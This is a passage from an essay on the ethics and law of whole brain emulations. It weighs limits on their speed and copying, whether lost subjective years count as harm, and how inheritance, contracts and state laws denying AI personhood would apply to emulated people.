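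Hanson's later post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* adds that high wages would make stealing and enslaving copies more tempting. It compares this to Russian serfdom, which the economist Paul Krugman traces to the 16th century, when new farmland made free labour expensive. Hanson's solution is to let wages fall until slaves are hardly cheaper than free workers. That would reduce the temptation, but only by making free workers nearly as poor as slaves.

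A tax on copies, which Hanson preferred to a ban, would also give people some reason to cheat. Hanson noted that using the tax to compensate the losers would move money from the poor to the relatively rich, if each copy is counted separately.

### Which limit serves which purpose

| Purpose | Would a speed limit be enough? | Would a limit on copies be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping one person from planning months ahead overnight | Yes | No |
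| Stopping fast politics from multiplying upheavals | Mostly | No |
| Keeping people's lived experience in step | Yes | No |
| Protecting wages from emulated workers | No, because copies can do the work | No, because fast workers can do it |
| Preventing a sudden lead in weapons research | Only for work that is hard to divide | No |
| Stopping the most easily copied values from taking over | No | Yes, if it applies to each original |
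| Preventing large superorganisms | No | Yes, with a rule about deletion |
| Protecting elections and welfare budgets from sheer numbers | No | Yes |

Weapons research illustrates how much difference combining a speed limit with a limit on copies could make. Suppose a tenth of the work cannot be divided among workers. A country that obeyed the speed limit but ran 1,000 copies of its best designer would work about ten times faster than a country with one copy, instead of 1,000 times faster. If it also obeyed a limit of ten copies, it would work about five times faster. It could still recruit ten different designers, as countries do now.

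Where both limits are necessary, one rule could replace them. The law could set a maximum for the subjective years that all of a person's running copies live in each calendar year:

total subjective years per calendar year = number of copies × average speed ratio

With a maximum of ten, somebody could run ten copies at biological speed or one at ten times that speed, but not ten at the faster speed. This would limit how much work any one person could sell, however they divided it between copies and speed. It would still let one person think ten times faster than a biological neighbour, so a society worried about that would need a separate speed limit or a lower maximum. With a maximum of one, two copies could run all year only if they averaged half biological speed.

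## What would the limits take from emulated people, and would that be unjust?

An emulated person who runs at 100 times biological speed lives a century in each calendar year. If a new law slowed her to biological speed, she would keep her memories and character but live only one year in each calendar year, as her biological neighbours do. How much the law would take from her depends on whether the other 99 years should count as years of life.

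### Does a fast year count as a hundred?

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that wherever the length of an experience matters morally in itself, it should be measured in subjective time. They don't argue for this principle, but they do distinguish subjective time from people's impressions of time. Someone on a stimulant may feel that an hour has dragged on, though their neurons work at about the usual speed. A brain model running 1,000 times faster than a brain goes through 1,000 times as much activity in that hour. Shulman and Bostrom also use subjective time to measure the benefit of a longer life. By that measure, slowing someone from 100 times biological speed to biological speed for 40 calendar years takes 3,960 subjective years of life from them.

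In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the philosopher Mogensen argues that how long an experience feels makes no difference in itself to how good or bad it is. He focuses on pain. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off, so felt duration must be something in the experience itself rather than a belief about its length. Mogensen considers two theories of what it might be.

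According to one theory, time seems to slow down when people's thoughts speed up relative to the events around them. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the accompanying thoughts move faster. Racing thoughts might make a pain more intense, but then it is worse because of its intensity, not because it seems to last longer.

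The other theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that a period feels longer when it contains more of them. People who watch a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, which suggests that they see in samples. Other animals may sample faster. The pied flycatcher, a small bird, can see a light flicker at up to 146 flashes per second, while for humans the flashes merge at about 60. But Mogensen thinks a mind with no frames is possible. If the number of frames determined how bad a pain was, and an unbroken experience counted as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for that mind than one second.

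Frames might still matter if people were briefly unconscious between them, because a faster mind could fill more of the gaps with pain. But there would be a low limit on how much pain this could add. If the gaps last as long as the frames, for example, filling them completely only doubles the pain, however fast the mind runs. Clock time would also still be the right measure, because the pain would get worse only by filling more of it.

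Many people favour subjective time because of a thought experiment, which Mogensen sets out in detail. Tiny probes record all of Simone's brain activity from birth to death. Engineers then run the recording as a simulation, once in less than an hour and once over several decades. The simulated Simone has the same experiences in the same order each time and can't tell which run she is in, so it seems both lives must feel equally good.

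Mogensen replies that before we can call two experiences indistinguishable, we have to decide which moments of one to compare with which moments of the other. If we match them by clock time, the two runs are very different, and matching them by subjective time assumes the conclusion. Accepting any matching that makes the experiences indistinguishable also fails. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second, and another such mind feels the same pain for two. If we pair each moment *t* of the shorter pain with moment 2*t* of the longer one, no pair differs, yet two seconds of pain are worse than one.

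A defender of subjective time could require the matching to pair each step of brain activity with an identical step. This would keep Simone's two lives equal but distinguish the two pains, because the longer one takes twice as many steps. Mogensen would object that a list of steps leaves out time, which a complete account of experience probably has to include. The doubt is reasonable, but measuring pain by clock time has results that are harder to believe than Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle. If an operator ran one second of toothache at a millionth of biological speed, it would count as eleven and a half days of pain, although the sufferer would have had only one second's worth of thoughts about it and would remember only one second.

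The speed limit would take a lot from emulated people even if Mogensen is right. His argument covers only pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and people want to live longer for other reasons too. In 4,000 lived years, somebody could learn several professions, read most of a good library and write a long shelf of books. Forty years would be enough for about a hundredth of that. We can measure this loss by counting books and professions, without deciding how long a pleasure lasts.

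### Losing years and losing pace

Suppose that Ada and Ben both run at 100 times biological speed. Ada's data centre will close in 40 calendar years and nobody can move her. Ben has secure backups and no expected end. If the law slows them both to biological speed, Ada will experience 40 more years of life instead of 4,000. Ben will still experience the next 4,000 years of his life, but they will take 4,000 calendar years instead of 40. He mainly loses speed and competitive position. A project that would have taken him 37 calendar days will now take ten years, and a rival in a country without the limit will finish it long before him.

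Most people's prospects would be somewhere between Ada's and Ben's. Let *h* be the chance per calendar year that something external, such as a war, destroys a person along with every saved state. Let *k* be the chance per lived year that living itself ends them, perhaps through a madness that nobody can reverse. If both chances are small and constant, and *r* is the speed ratio, then

expected lived years = r ÷ (h + r × k)

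| What ends the person's life | Lived years at a ratio of 100 | Lived years at a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date 40 calendar years away | 4,000 | 40 |
| A 0.1% risk per calendar year | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| A 0.1% risk per lived year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both of these risks | 990 | 500 |
| A fund that can pay for 500 lived years | 500 | 500 |

The last row uses Hanson's assumption that a lived year costs about the same at any speed. If the fund earns interest, the slower person gets more lived years from it. So a poor but safe person might lose no years, while a rich person living under threat of war could lose nearly all of theirs.

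The table assumes that the rest of the world stays the same. A limit that slowed everybody might also make wars rarer in calendar time, which would lower *h* and restore some of the lost life. A strict body requirement would raise *h* for anyone without a good backup, because robots have accidents. But its main harm is that it takes away the freedom to choose one's shape.

Slowed people may have a complaint even though nobody else has ever had 4,000 years. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) describe a woman of 80 who has ten years left to live, and her artificial twin, who has a thousand but is like her in every other relevant way. They think the twin's destruction would arguably be more tragic than the woman's death. If so, the size of a loss depends on what the person would have had, even when that is far more than other people get.

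### Who deserves equal treatment?

Two principles in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter bear on whether the limits discriminate. Under substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Under ontogeny non-discrimination, the same is true of two beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare rejecting the first principle to racism, because whether a being is made of silicon or carbon matters no more in itself than skin colour does. In support of the second, they point out that even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same moral status as any other baby.

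Neither principle implies that a computer can be conscious. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the name "substrate non-discrimination" misleading for this reason. Someone who believes that only biological neurons produce consciousness can accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests.

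Schwitzgebel and Garza reach a similar position by a more general route:

1. If one being deserves less moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them that explains why.
2. Some possible artificial minds do not differ from human beings in any relevant way.
3. So some possible artificial minds deserve about as much moral consideration as human beings.

An emulated person is perhaps the easiest such mind to imagine. Schwitzgebel and Garza also argue that a person keeps their rights when a surgeon replaces a small damaged part of their brain with an artificial part that does the same job. Repeating the operation would eventually produce a person with an entirely artificial brain and the same rights as before.

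In their view, only psychological and social properties can be relevant differences. Social properties include relationships such as parenthood and citizenship, so a hostile government could refuse citizenship to emulated people and then cite their lack of citizenship as the relevant difference. The argument works against this only if the refusal needs to be justified too, as it surely does.

Speed is a real psychological difference, but a poor basis for lower status, because an operator can change it in a moment without changing the person's character or abilities. Speed may still affect how others should treat someone of equal status. Bostrom and Shulman stress that equal status does not always require equal treatment. A hospital with one dose of a life-saving drug might give it to a younger patient, who will benefit for longer, without ranking the older one lower as a person. They also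 accept that practical reasons can justify legal distinctions between equals, such as limits on the political power of illegally mass-produced copies.

Shulman and Bostrom add that our duties to a mind built very differently from ours might well differ from our duties to one another. They explicitly exclude minds very similar to human ones, and give whole brain emulations as the example. A government would therefore have to defend the limits by pointing to something emulated people can do, not by saying that they are a different sort of being.

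Shulman and Bostrom test limits on copying by asking whether we would accept the same rule for biological people with the same ability. Their test can also be applied to speed. If a pill made biological people think and move 100 times faster, with no side effects, legislators would probably keep users out of chess tournaments, and might restrict them in financial markets and elections. They would find it harder to justify stopping somebody from taking the pill at home to write novels. The pill would give a patient with one year to live a hundred years' worth of experience, so banning it would look like banning a cure.

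The test therefore supports limits on particular uses of speed more strongly than a general limit on speed. A general limit would pass the test only if private use were also dangerous, for example because nobody could tell whether a sped-up person was writing a novel or planning a coup.

### A rule about speed, or about a kind of person?

A legislature could word the limit to apply to everyone, as road speed limits do, by forbidding any person to think faster than a human brain. But only emulated people could break that law, and neutral wording has often hidden a rule aimed at one group. Several American states once required voters to pass a literacy test, which officials used to keep Black citizens from voting. Some states exempted men from the test if their ancestors had voted before the Civil War ended slavery.

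A better guide is how much of life a rule covers, and whether the people it affects can avoid it.

| Rule | Whom it mainly affects | What it covers | How people can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road speed limit | All drivers | Driving on public roads | Use a racetrack or take a train |
| Doping rules | Competitive athletes | What athletes put in their bodies | Leave the sport |
| Campaign finance limits | Rich donors | Some political spending | Spend the money on something else |
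| Segregation laws | People of one descent | Schools, housing, transport and marriage | They cannot |
| General speed limit on emulated people | Emulated people | Every waking moment | They cannot, except by pausing |
| Speed limit in elections, markets and courts | Emulated people | Those activities | Do something else at full speed |

Speed limits on roads are the comparison that most helps supporters of the rule. They restrict a capacity because using it endangers others, and they apply to careful and reckless drivers alike because police can't assess each driver's skill. But they delay a driver by only a few minutes per trip. A limit on thinking speed could take away most of the life an emulated person would otherwise have, so justifying it would require a much greater danger and much better evidence of that danger.

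Sport offers a closer parallel, because sports authorities have restricted a capacity that people were born with. In 2018 the governing body of athletics ruled that some women with naturally high testosterone had to lower it to compete at certain distances. The runner Caster Semenya challenged the rule, and in 2019 the Court of Arbitration for Sport found it discriminatory. A majority of the judges still upheld it as a necessary, reasonable and proportionate way to protect fair competition. A rule can therefore single out a group and still be defensible. However, the ruling covered only entry to certain races, and Semenya remained free to run as fast as she liked everywhere else.

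Campaign finance limits, Bostrom and Shulman's own comparison, are also narrow. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court upheld limits on donations to candidates, because large donations can corrupt them, but struck down limits on what people spend on their own political speech. It rejected the idea that the government may restrict some people's speech to give others relatively more influence. Other democracies disagree and do limit spending. But no country forbids people to be billionaires on the grounds that they might use the money in politics.

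By these standards, a general speed limit resembles segregation in how much of life it covers and how hard it is to avoid. An important difference is that segregation gave its victims worse schools and seats than other people had, while an emulated person at a ratio of 1 lives as fast as everybody else. The limit might also address a real danger, which segregation did not.

Bostrom and Shulman say the most critical purpose of the non-discrimination principles is to stop digital minds from becoming an "abused subordinate caste". They also say societies may need to narrow the principles to reach an arrangement that is politically feasible and broadly acceptable. There should be a limit to how far societies can narrow them, because segregation was once broadly acceptable to the people who could vote.

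Unfairness could also make the limits less safe. Dearnaley predicts in *3. Uploading* that uploads will resent second-class treatment as much as anybody would, and adds in a reply to a commenter that a high-tech society is not safe with even a few bitterly unhappy people who have the skill to sabotage it. People whom a law had deprived of thousands of years might be that unhappy, and many would know a lot about computers.

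### Making everyone equally slow

If equality is good in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be good in one respect, because it would make them equal to the blind. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this argument the levelling-down objection in the 1990s. Kurt Vonnegut had already used the idea in a short story, "Harrison Bergeron" (1961), in which the government makes clever people wear a radio that interrupts their thoughts with a loud noise about every twenty seconds.

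The objection defeats a speed limit whose only purpose is equality. Suppose an emulated mathematician runs at 1,000 times biological speed, talks to nobody and publishes one proof per calendar month. Slowing her down would delay the proofs without benefiting biological people.

The argument against limiting speed has less force where one person's speed makes another worse off. A fast trader profits partly by acting before slower traders can, so slowing the fast one leaves money for the rest. Emulated people might welcome a limit on trading speed if each of them was paying for faster hardware to keep up with the others. But Ada's 4,000 years of life are worth no less to her if Ben has 4,000 too. A general limit would take away those years along with the advantage over others, and only the advantage has anything to do with fairness.

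A society worried about inequality could help biological people instead of limiting emulated ones. As *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out, many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and few people call this unfair discrimination. Giving biological people longer deadlines or free expert advice would be no more unfair to faster emulated people.

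Shulman and Bostrom's compromise is also an alternative to levelling down. They imagine giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds that benefit enormously from them, and 0.01 per cent to humans. They suggest this could be over 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. According to the forum post, they do not explain this step, which presumably relies on extra wealth mattering less to people who are already very rich. The compromise also leaves out power, since humans with 0.01 per cent of the resources would stay rich only as long as the owners of the rest allowed it.

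### Protecting ordinary people from superior ones

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, gives a different reason to limit people. He argues that technology could create "post-persons", beings with higher moral status than ours, and that it would be wrong to risk creating them.

Many philosophers think no such status exists. The bioethicist Allen Buchanan, for instance, treats personhood as a threshold. On his view, anyone who can reason about what to do and hold others to account is a person, and reasoning better does not make them more of one. Agar replies that there may be another threshold above it. A language school puts students with different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced one. Similarly, all humans might share one status while a mind far beyond the human range has a higher one.

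We can't say what would earn a being the higher status, and Agar thinks we should expect this. If the status depends on a kind of reasoning that we lack, we couldn't describe that reasoning properly without being able to do it. We would have to take the word of cleverer beings, much as a student may accept from mathematicians that 0.999… equals 1 while still finding it absurd.

Post-persons could then be justified in sacrificing us for their benefit, perhaps in lethal medical experiments, as we now sacrifice monkeys for ours. Agar concludes that we should avoid creating beings with such needs, since we have no duty to create them.

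Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but argues that creating them need not be wrong. Humans often mistreat monkeys, but Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us only in morally justified ways, so the monkeys' experience is a poor guide to ours. Post-persons might owe us compensation for any harm and pay it. Their lives might also be good enough to outweigh the harm. Douglas imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world that has only animals. The animals would suffer, but it is far from clear that adding people would be wrong. Another reply, *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013), objects that Agar's argument favours ordinary persons from the start.

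The more basic problem with applying Agar's argument to emulated people is that speed does not make anyone a post-person. A mind that reasons as we do, only faster, has no kind of reasoning that we lack. If Agar is right, his argument supports a ban on enhancement, but it gives little reason to limit speed or require a body.

Speed could still strengthen someone's claim on resources without raising their status. Shulman and Bostrom list it among the ways to become a super-beneficiary, a being that gets far more well-being from given resources than a human can. If computing costs $1 per hour at biological speed, one person limited to that speed can use at most $8,760 worth a year. At 1,000 times the speed, the same person could use $8.76 million worth a year to experience more life. A speed limit would cap how much any one emulated person could plausibly ask for, which biological people might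 welcome. The saving would disappear if the money went to a thousand copies at biological speed instead.

Agar's advice to avoid creating needy beings also comes too late for people who already exist. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people benefit personally from speeding up, so the gain counts even under a moral theory concerned only with existing people. Douglas makes the same point about enhancement, which may benefit the people who undergo it.

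Humans might instead claim a right to favour their own kind, as states favour their citizens. Shulman and Bostrom advise anyone tempted by this claim to look carefully at how earlier generations used similar ones to justify oppression. They also note that a preference for members of our communities would extend to digital minds who work beside us. It would extend even more clearly to emulated people, since many of them would be somebody's parent or old friend.

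### Do human rights fit such minds?

*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a sceptical response to that paper, argues that ideas such as rights, consent and exploitation make sense for creatures whose evolution left them hating servitude. An artificial mind might have quite different needs. If developers trained a system solely to post political advertisements, banning it from social media might hurt it as much as suffocation hurts us, and "freedom of speech" would be the wrong name for what it had lost. One of the original paper's authors replied that analogies with humans probably work poorly here, but that reasoning from first principles might go wrong at least as often.

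The criticism applies to minds that engineers design from scratch, but hardly to emulated people. A faithful emulation has the drives that evolution gave the original person, including a dislike of being ordered about. Human rights therefore suit emulated people better than they suit any other digital mind, at least until selection or editing changes what emulated people want.

The essay does apply to emulated people in one respect. Like Dearnaley's, it suggests that human cooperation depends partly on rough equality of power. This is a reason to be cautious about very fast people, but not to deny them rights. The same could be said of kings, and the remedy was to limit what they could do to others.

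### Agreeing to the limits before the scan

The limits are easiest to defend if people accept them before they are scanned. Someone who agrees to live at biological speed in one human-like body gives up nothing they already have. They also understand what they are agreeing to better than they could understand most other choices about emulation, because they have lived that way all their life.

But many of those who sign will be dying. Dearnaley expects that people would refuse uploading if they knew it would make them second-class citizens, except perhaps when it was their only way to avoid death, and that they would campaign for uploads' rights while they were still alive. A dying person's signature would then show that they preferred the limits to death, but they would also prefer almost any other terms short of torture.

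Their consent still counts for something. Patients agree to dangerous operations every day because they will otherwise die, and surgeons rightly act on that consent. But a surgeon asks the patient to accept only what the treatment involves. English courts are suspicious of rescuers who ask for more than the rescue involves. In 1903 a tug master told the master of a ship in danger that he would not pass a rope for less than £1,000, and the ship's master agreed. The court set the agreement aside and awarded £200.

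A speed limit imposed to protect the public is easier to defend than the tug master's price. It resembles quarantining a rescued passenger who has an infectious disease. The danger to others justifies the quarantine, and the passenger's agreement adds little. Likewise, a legislature may limit fast people whether or not they agreed, provided they are dangerous enough. If they are not that dangerous, an agreement they signed while dying does not make the limit fair.

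A government that permits scanning only on strict terms has to justify those terms. It might answer that it need not permit scanning at all, so offering it on strict terms can only help. This would be a good answer from a charity with a single scanner, but a government that also forbids everyone else to offer better terms is partly responsible for the lack of alternatives.

It is also unclear whether the emulated person is the one who promised to accept the limits. Bostrom and Shulman think emulation can count as survival, much like waking from a coma, in which case the emulated person made the promise. If they are wrong, the original made it for someone else. Either way, the promise might have to last for centuries. Courts generally refuse to enforce a contract to become a slave, partly because people should not be able to sign away their whole future. If the emulated person could ask a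 court to review the limit every few decades, it would depend much less on the original consent.

### Slowing people who already run fast

A limit imposed later is harder to justify. A couple might have lawfully lived at 100 times biological speed for five calendar years, which gave them 500 lived years together, and most of their friends might live at the same speed. If a new law slows the couple to biological speed, they keep their memories but may lose most of the years they expected to live. Friends abroad who are still fast will live a century in the couple's next year. The couple never agreed to the change, and they may have given up their biological lives for the better ones they expected under the old law.

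If the danger is serious, the government may still have to impose the limits, as it sometimes has to take a family's house to build a flood barrier, but it would then owe emulated people compensation. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI systems, too, may deserve compensation for restrictions that public safety requires. They think the case for compensation is especially strong once better law enforcement has made the restrictions unnecessary, and they propose saving the states of early systems so that those systems can benefit later.

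A government could compensate emulated people for lost time by letting them run faster later. Over ten calendar years at a ratio of 1, each of the couple would live 990 fewer years than at a ratio of 100. A little over 13 months at a ratio of 1,000 would then make up the difference. This would not help anybody who was destroyed in the meantime, or restore friendships with people who had since lived another thousand years. The couple could also pause until the limit ended, but they would have to trust the government that had slowed them down to let somebody wake them.

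## Would emulated people be persons in law?

A being can matter morally and still have almost no rights that a court will enforce. Enslaved people in the United States were in that position until 1865, and an emulated person would be today. That person's legal status would determine whether deleting them was murder, whether they kept the original's house and marriage, and how long a prison sentence would last for them.

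### Natural and artificial persons

Lawyers call human beings natural persons, and they call companies, cities and other bodies that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties artificial persons. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) describes two theories of what natural and artificial persons have in common. On the orthodox theory, which the American jurist John Chipman Gray set out in 1909, a person is anything that has legal rights or duties. The legal scholar Visa Kurki objects that courts do not use the word this way. For example, cruelty laws arguably give animals rights, but judges do not call animals persons. Kurki treats personhood as a bundle of separate powers, liabilities and protections, none of which is essential.

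| | Can make contracts and sue | Can be liable or punished | Has legal protection from violence | Can own property | Can be property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Infant | Only through a guardian | Generally no | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Has no body to protect | Yes | Yes, through its shares |
| Enslaved American before 1865 | Rarely | Yes | Very little | Generally no | Yes |
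| Pet dog | No | No | Some | Only through a trust | Yes |
| Emulated person today | No | No | No | No | Their hardware, certainly |

Kurki's theory is more useful here, because a legislature could grant the parts of the bundle separately, and very unfairly. In 1859 Chief Justice Taney ruled that an enslaved woman was a "person" under a law against stealing mail, so a court could punish her, although the law treated her as property in most other respects. Some scholars now want legal personhood for AI mainly so that courts can hold AI systems liable. A legislature that gave emulated people liability and nothing else would put them in much the same position as that woman.

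Under current law, an emulated person is neither a natural person nor an artificial one. Natural persons are living human beings, and no court has extended the term to software. Artificial persons exist because a statute creates them or somebody registers them. Registering an emulated person as a company would be a poor substitute, since a company's owners may sell or dissolve it.

### Would laws against AI personhood apply?

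Some American states have begun to settle the question, probably without meaning to. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have considered or passed laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status.

| State | Position in mid-2026 | What the law or bill provides |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | No personhood for AI, inanimate objects, nonhuman animals or "environmental elements" |
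| Utah | Law since 2024 | No government body, including a court, may grant or recognise personhood in AI, inanimate objects or nonhuman life |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | A general definition of "person", without the ban in the original bill |
| Tennessee | Passed in April; reports differ on whether it is law | AI is not a "human being", "life" or a "natural person" |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March | No personhood for AI |
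| Ohio | Pending | AI systems are "nonsentient entities" and cannot acquire any form of personhood |
| Missouri | Pending | An "AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act" |

The Regulatory Review lists North Dakota among the states that have ruled out AI personhood, but Liebman explains that legislators removed the ban before passing the bill. The Regulatory Review also listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor had already signed it. Oklahoma's bill seems to have stalled. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, was looking for ways to bring back some of his ideas. The description of Ohio's bill comes from Terjesen and Ryall's *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (2026), an opinion piece supporting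 the bill.

Neither Idaho's statute nor the bill that became Utah's law, the Utah Legislature's *Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024), defines artificial intelligence. An emulated person's lawyer could argue that the client's intelligence is natural, because nobody designed it, and that only the machine running it is artificial. The hearings Liebman describes offer this argument some support, because the sponsors talked about orangutans, rivers, cows and robot sex workers, but never about people whose brains had been scanned.

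In Utah the argument would probably fail anyway. The bill defined a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, and something with no cells is hard to place in a species. Its sponsor, Walt Brooks, told a committee that the bill "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". A judge hostile to the argument could also rely on the ban on personhood for an "inanimate object".

Other definitions are more detailed. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* adopts the definition in federal law, and Utah Code's *Definitions* (2026), from a chapter on policing, uses similar wording. Both cover a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of "human-defined objectives". An emulated person has her own objectives, but she can also work towards a client's, as any lawyer does, so the definition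 probably covers her. She could object that it would also cover every human lawyer if brains counted as machines, but a court would very likely answer that computers are machines and brains are not.

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system more broadly, as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as decisions or content. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and humans need not have defined them. An emulated person could dispute little in this definition except the word "designed". The Act does not define who is a person, but it would regulate her as a product. If she worked sorting job applications, she would count as a high-risk system, and a natural person would have to oversee her.

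Supporters of the American laws have a reasonable concern about liability. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Maynard says companies should not be able to blame accidents on their AI. The danger is smaller with an emulated person who has savings and fears prison, but a company could still give its riskiest work to a copy with no money and leave the victims to sue her. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the employer liable as well, as the law usually does when employees cause accidents at work.

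Emulated people would probably have trouble persuading legislators who have rejected AI personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that the states with laws against AI personhood have also declared embryos to be people. Their legislators apparently care more about human biology, which emulated people lack, than about present mental abilities.

A later legislature could repeal any of these laws, since they are ordinary statutes. Even with its act in force, Utah could probably make it a crime to delete an emulated person, just as it forbids cruelty to animals without calling them persons. But an emulated person still could not sue in her own name. No court has yet interpreted Utah's act, because a judge dismissed the one challenge to it in May 2025 without deciding whether the act was constitutional.

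### Death, inheritance and marriage

Scanning destroys the brain, so the original would be legally dead. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that scanning a living person would be equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Where assisted suicide is illegal, technicians would have to wait for a natural death and preserve the brain immediately afterwards. *Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving people, mentions the long-standing idea that emulating a preserved brain could revive the person.

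If so, the heirs would already have the house when the owner woke up. They would also have a strong financial reason to argue that the emulation was a different person. The law already deals with a similar problem when a court declares a missing person dead and the person comes back. In England the court can then order the return of some property, but the marriage stays ended. A legislature could adapt these rules for emulated people, perhaps by freezing the estate until an emulation was running or a deadline had passed.

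Until the law changed, a dying person could try to leave money to a trust that paid for the emulation's computing. Liebman notes that animals can already benefit from trusts. A court would have to accept a trust for software as valid, and the trustees would control the money.

Copies complicate inheritance further. Sandberg asks whether they should start with equal shares of the original's property, and whether inactive backups should get a share. Suppose two copies, Ana and Bea, split $900,000 equally, and Bea then makes two more copies of herself. If the law divides the estate again among all four, each gets $225,000, and Ana loses half her money because Bea copied herself. If the law divides it by branches, as many countries do when grandchildren inherit a dead parent's share, Ana keeps $450,000, and Bea and her two copies get $150,000 each. Dividing by branches is better, because people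 who copy themselves then divide only their own share. Backups should get nothing until they run, or anyone could claim a larger share by saving more files.

Ana and Bea would both remember the wedding. If the law treated both as the continuing spouse, the widower would have two wives, which most countries forbid. A simpler rule would let the death end the marriage and allow him to marry either of them again, or neither. The law would then have to allow emulated people to marry, and Maynard cited people's attempts to marry AI companions as one of his reasons for denying AI personhood.

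### Contracts and crimes after copying

Sandberg also asks whether a contract binds both copies when one of the parties is copied. A client who paid for a year of work should get one year, not two, so the copies could agree which of them would do it. Creditors, however, would need to be able to collect the whole debt from either copy, though only once. Otherwise a debtor could make a copy, give it all the money and let the other one go bankrupt with the debt.

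Crimes committed before the copying are harder. If only one copy is guilty, a murderer can send one to prison and go free as the other. If all are guilty, a five-year sentence for a thief with ten copies becomes 50 years in prison in total. The second result is strange but easier to defend, because each copy remembers committing the theft and none serves more than five years. The law would need an exception for copies that somebody else made after the crime without the thief's consent, if only to stop a vengeful victim from multiplying the punishment.

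Saved states could also be evidence. In *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests that courts could consult an archived copy from just before a crime to infer what the accused knew and intended. An archived copy could also explain what somebody meant by an ambiguous will. But many countries do not force people to testify against themselves, and questioning a saved copy of the accused would come close to doing that. Unless the protection covered saved states, anyone who kept backups would in effect have given it up.

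### Who owns the scan and the computer?

The company that scans a brain would have a good claim to own the data, and the owner of a data centre would own the machines that run the emulation. In 1990 the California Supreme Court held that John Moore, a leukaemia patient, did not own cells that his doctors had removed and turned into a valuable cell line, though he could sue them for not telling him. If courts treated scans the same way, an emulated person might not own the record of her own mind.

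Sandberg proposed in 2014 that emulated people should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, since it is "in a sense their physical bodies". But the cost of computing may force most emulated people to rent, and even those who own a computer would depend on others for electricity, cooling and repairs. Tenants would need at least as much protection from eviction as hospital patients have from being put out on the street.

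Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, also mention ownership of hardware and warn of "operator lock-in". If a company builds its brain models for its own specialised chips, its customers may be unable to move to another operator. A legal right to leave would then be useless unless the law also required the models to be in formats that other operators could run.

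### A law that counts in clock time

Legal periods run by the calendar. An emulated tenant running at 100 times biological speed, given 30 days' notice, would have over eight subjective years to find somewhere else. The table lists some common periods, several from English law, and shows what would happen if the law counted an emulated person's subjective time instead.

| Legal period | Subjective time at a ratio of 100, if the law counts clock time | Clock time at a ratio of 100, if the law counts subjective time |
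|---|---|---|
| 24 hours in police custody before charge | 100 days | 14 minutes |
| 30 days' notice | 8.2 years | 7.2 hours |
| About 26 weeks for a divorce | 50 years | 1.8 days |
| 6 years to sue over a broken contract | 600 years | 22 days |
| 5 years in prison | 500 years | 18 days |
| 18 years to become an adult | 1,800 years | 66 days |

Changing every period to subjective time would be a mistake, because many periods give people time to act in the outside world as well as time to think. The tenant could read every available contract in 7.2 hours, but a biological landlord might be asleep the whole time. When a period involves two people, the law would also have to choose whose time to count. If a fast person cheated a biological one and the law counted the fast person's time, the victim would have 22 days to discover the fraud and sue. If it counted the victim's time, the accused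 would live under the threat of a lawsuit for up to 600 subjective years.

The age of majority is a rough measure of maturity, so it makes more sense to count it in subjective time. Even so, a child scanned at ten and run at 100 times biological speed would reach 18 in about a month, after eight subjective years almost cut off from biological parents. An emulation of a child's brain might not mature at all unless the model included how brains grow. For copies of adults, the law could simply carry over the original's age, so a copy of a 40-year-old would start at 40 rather than zero.

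Limits on working hours would also fail, though less obviously. The European Union allows an average of 48 hours' work a week and requires 11 hours of rest in each 24. An employee emulated at 100 times biological speed who worked 48 clock hours a week would still work the usual share of their time. But the 13 hours between rest periods would feel like 54 days without a break, and the rest itself would feel like more than six weeks. The limits on daily work and rest would therefore have to count subjective hours.

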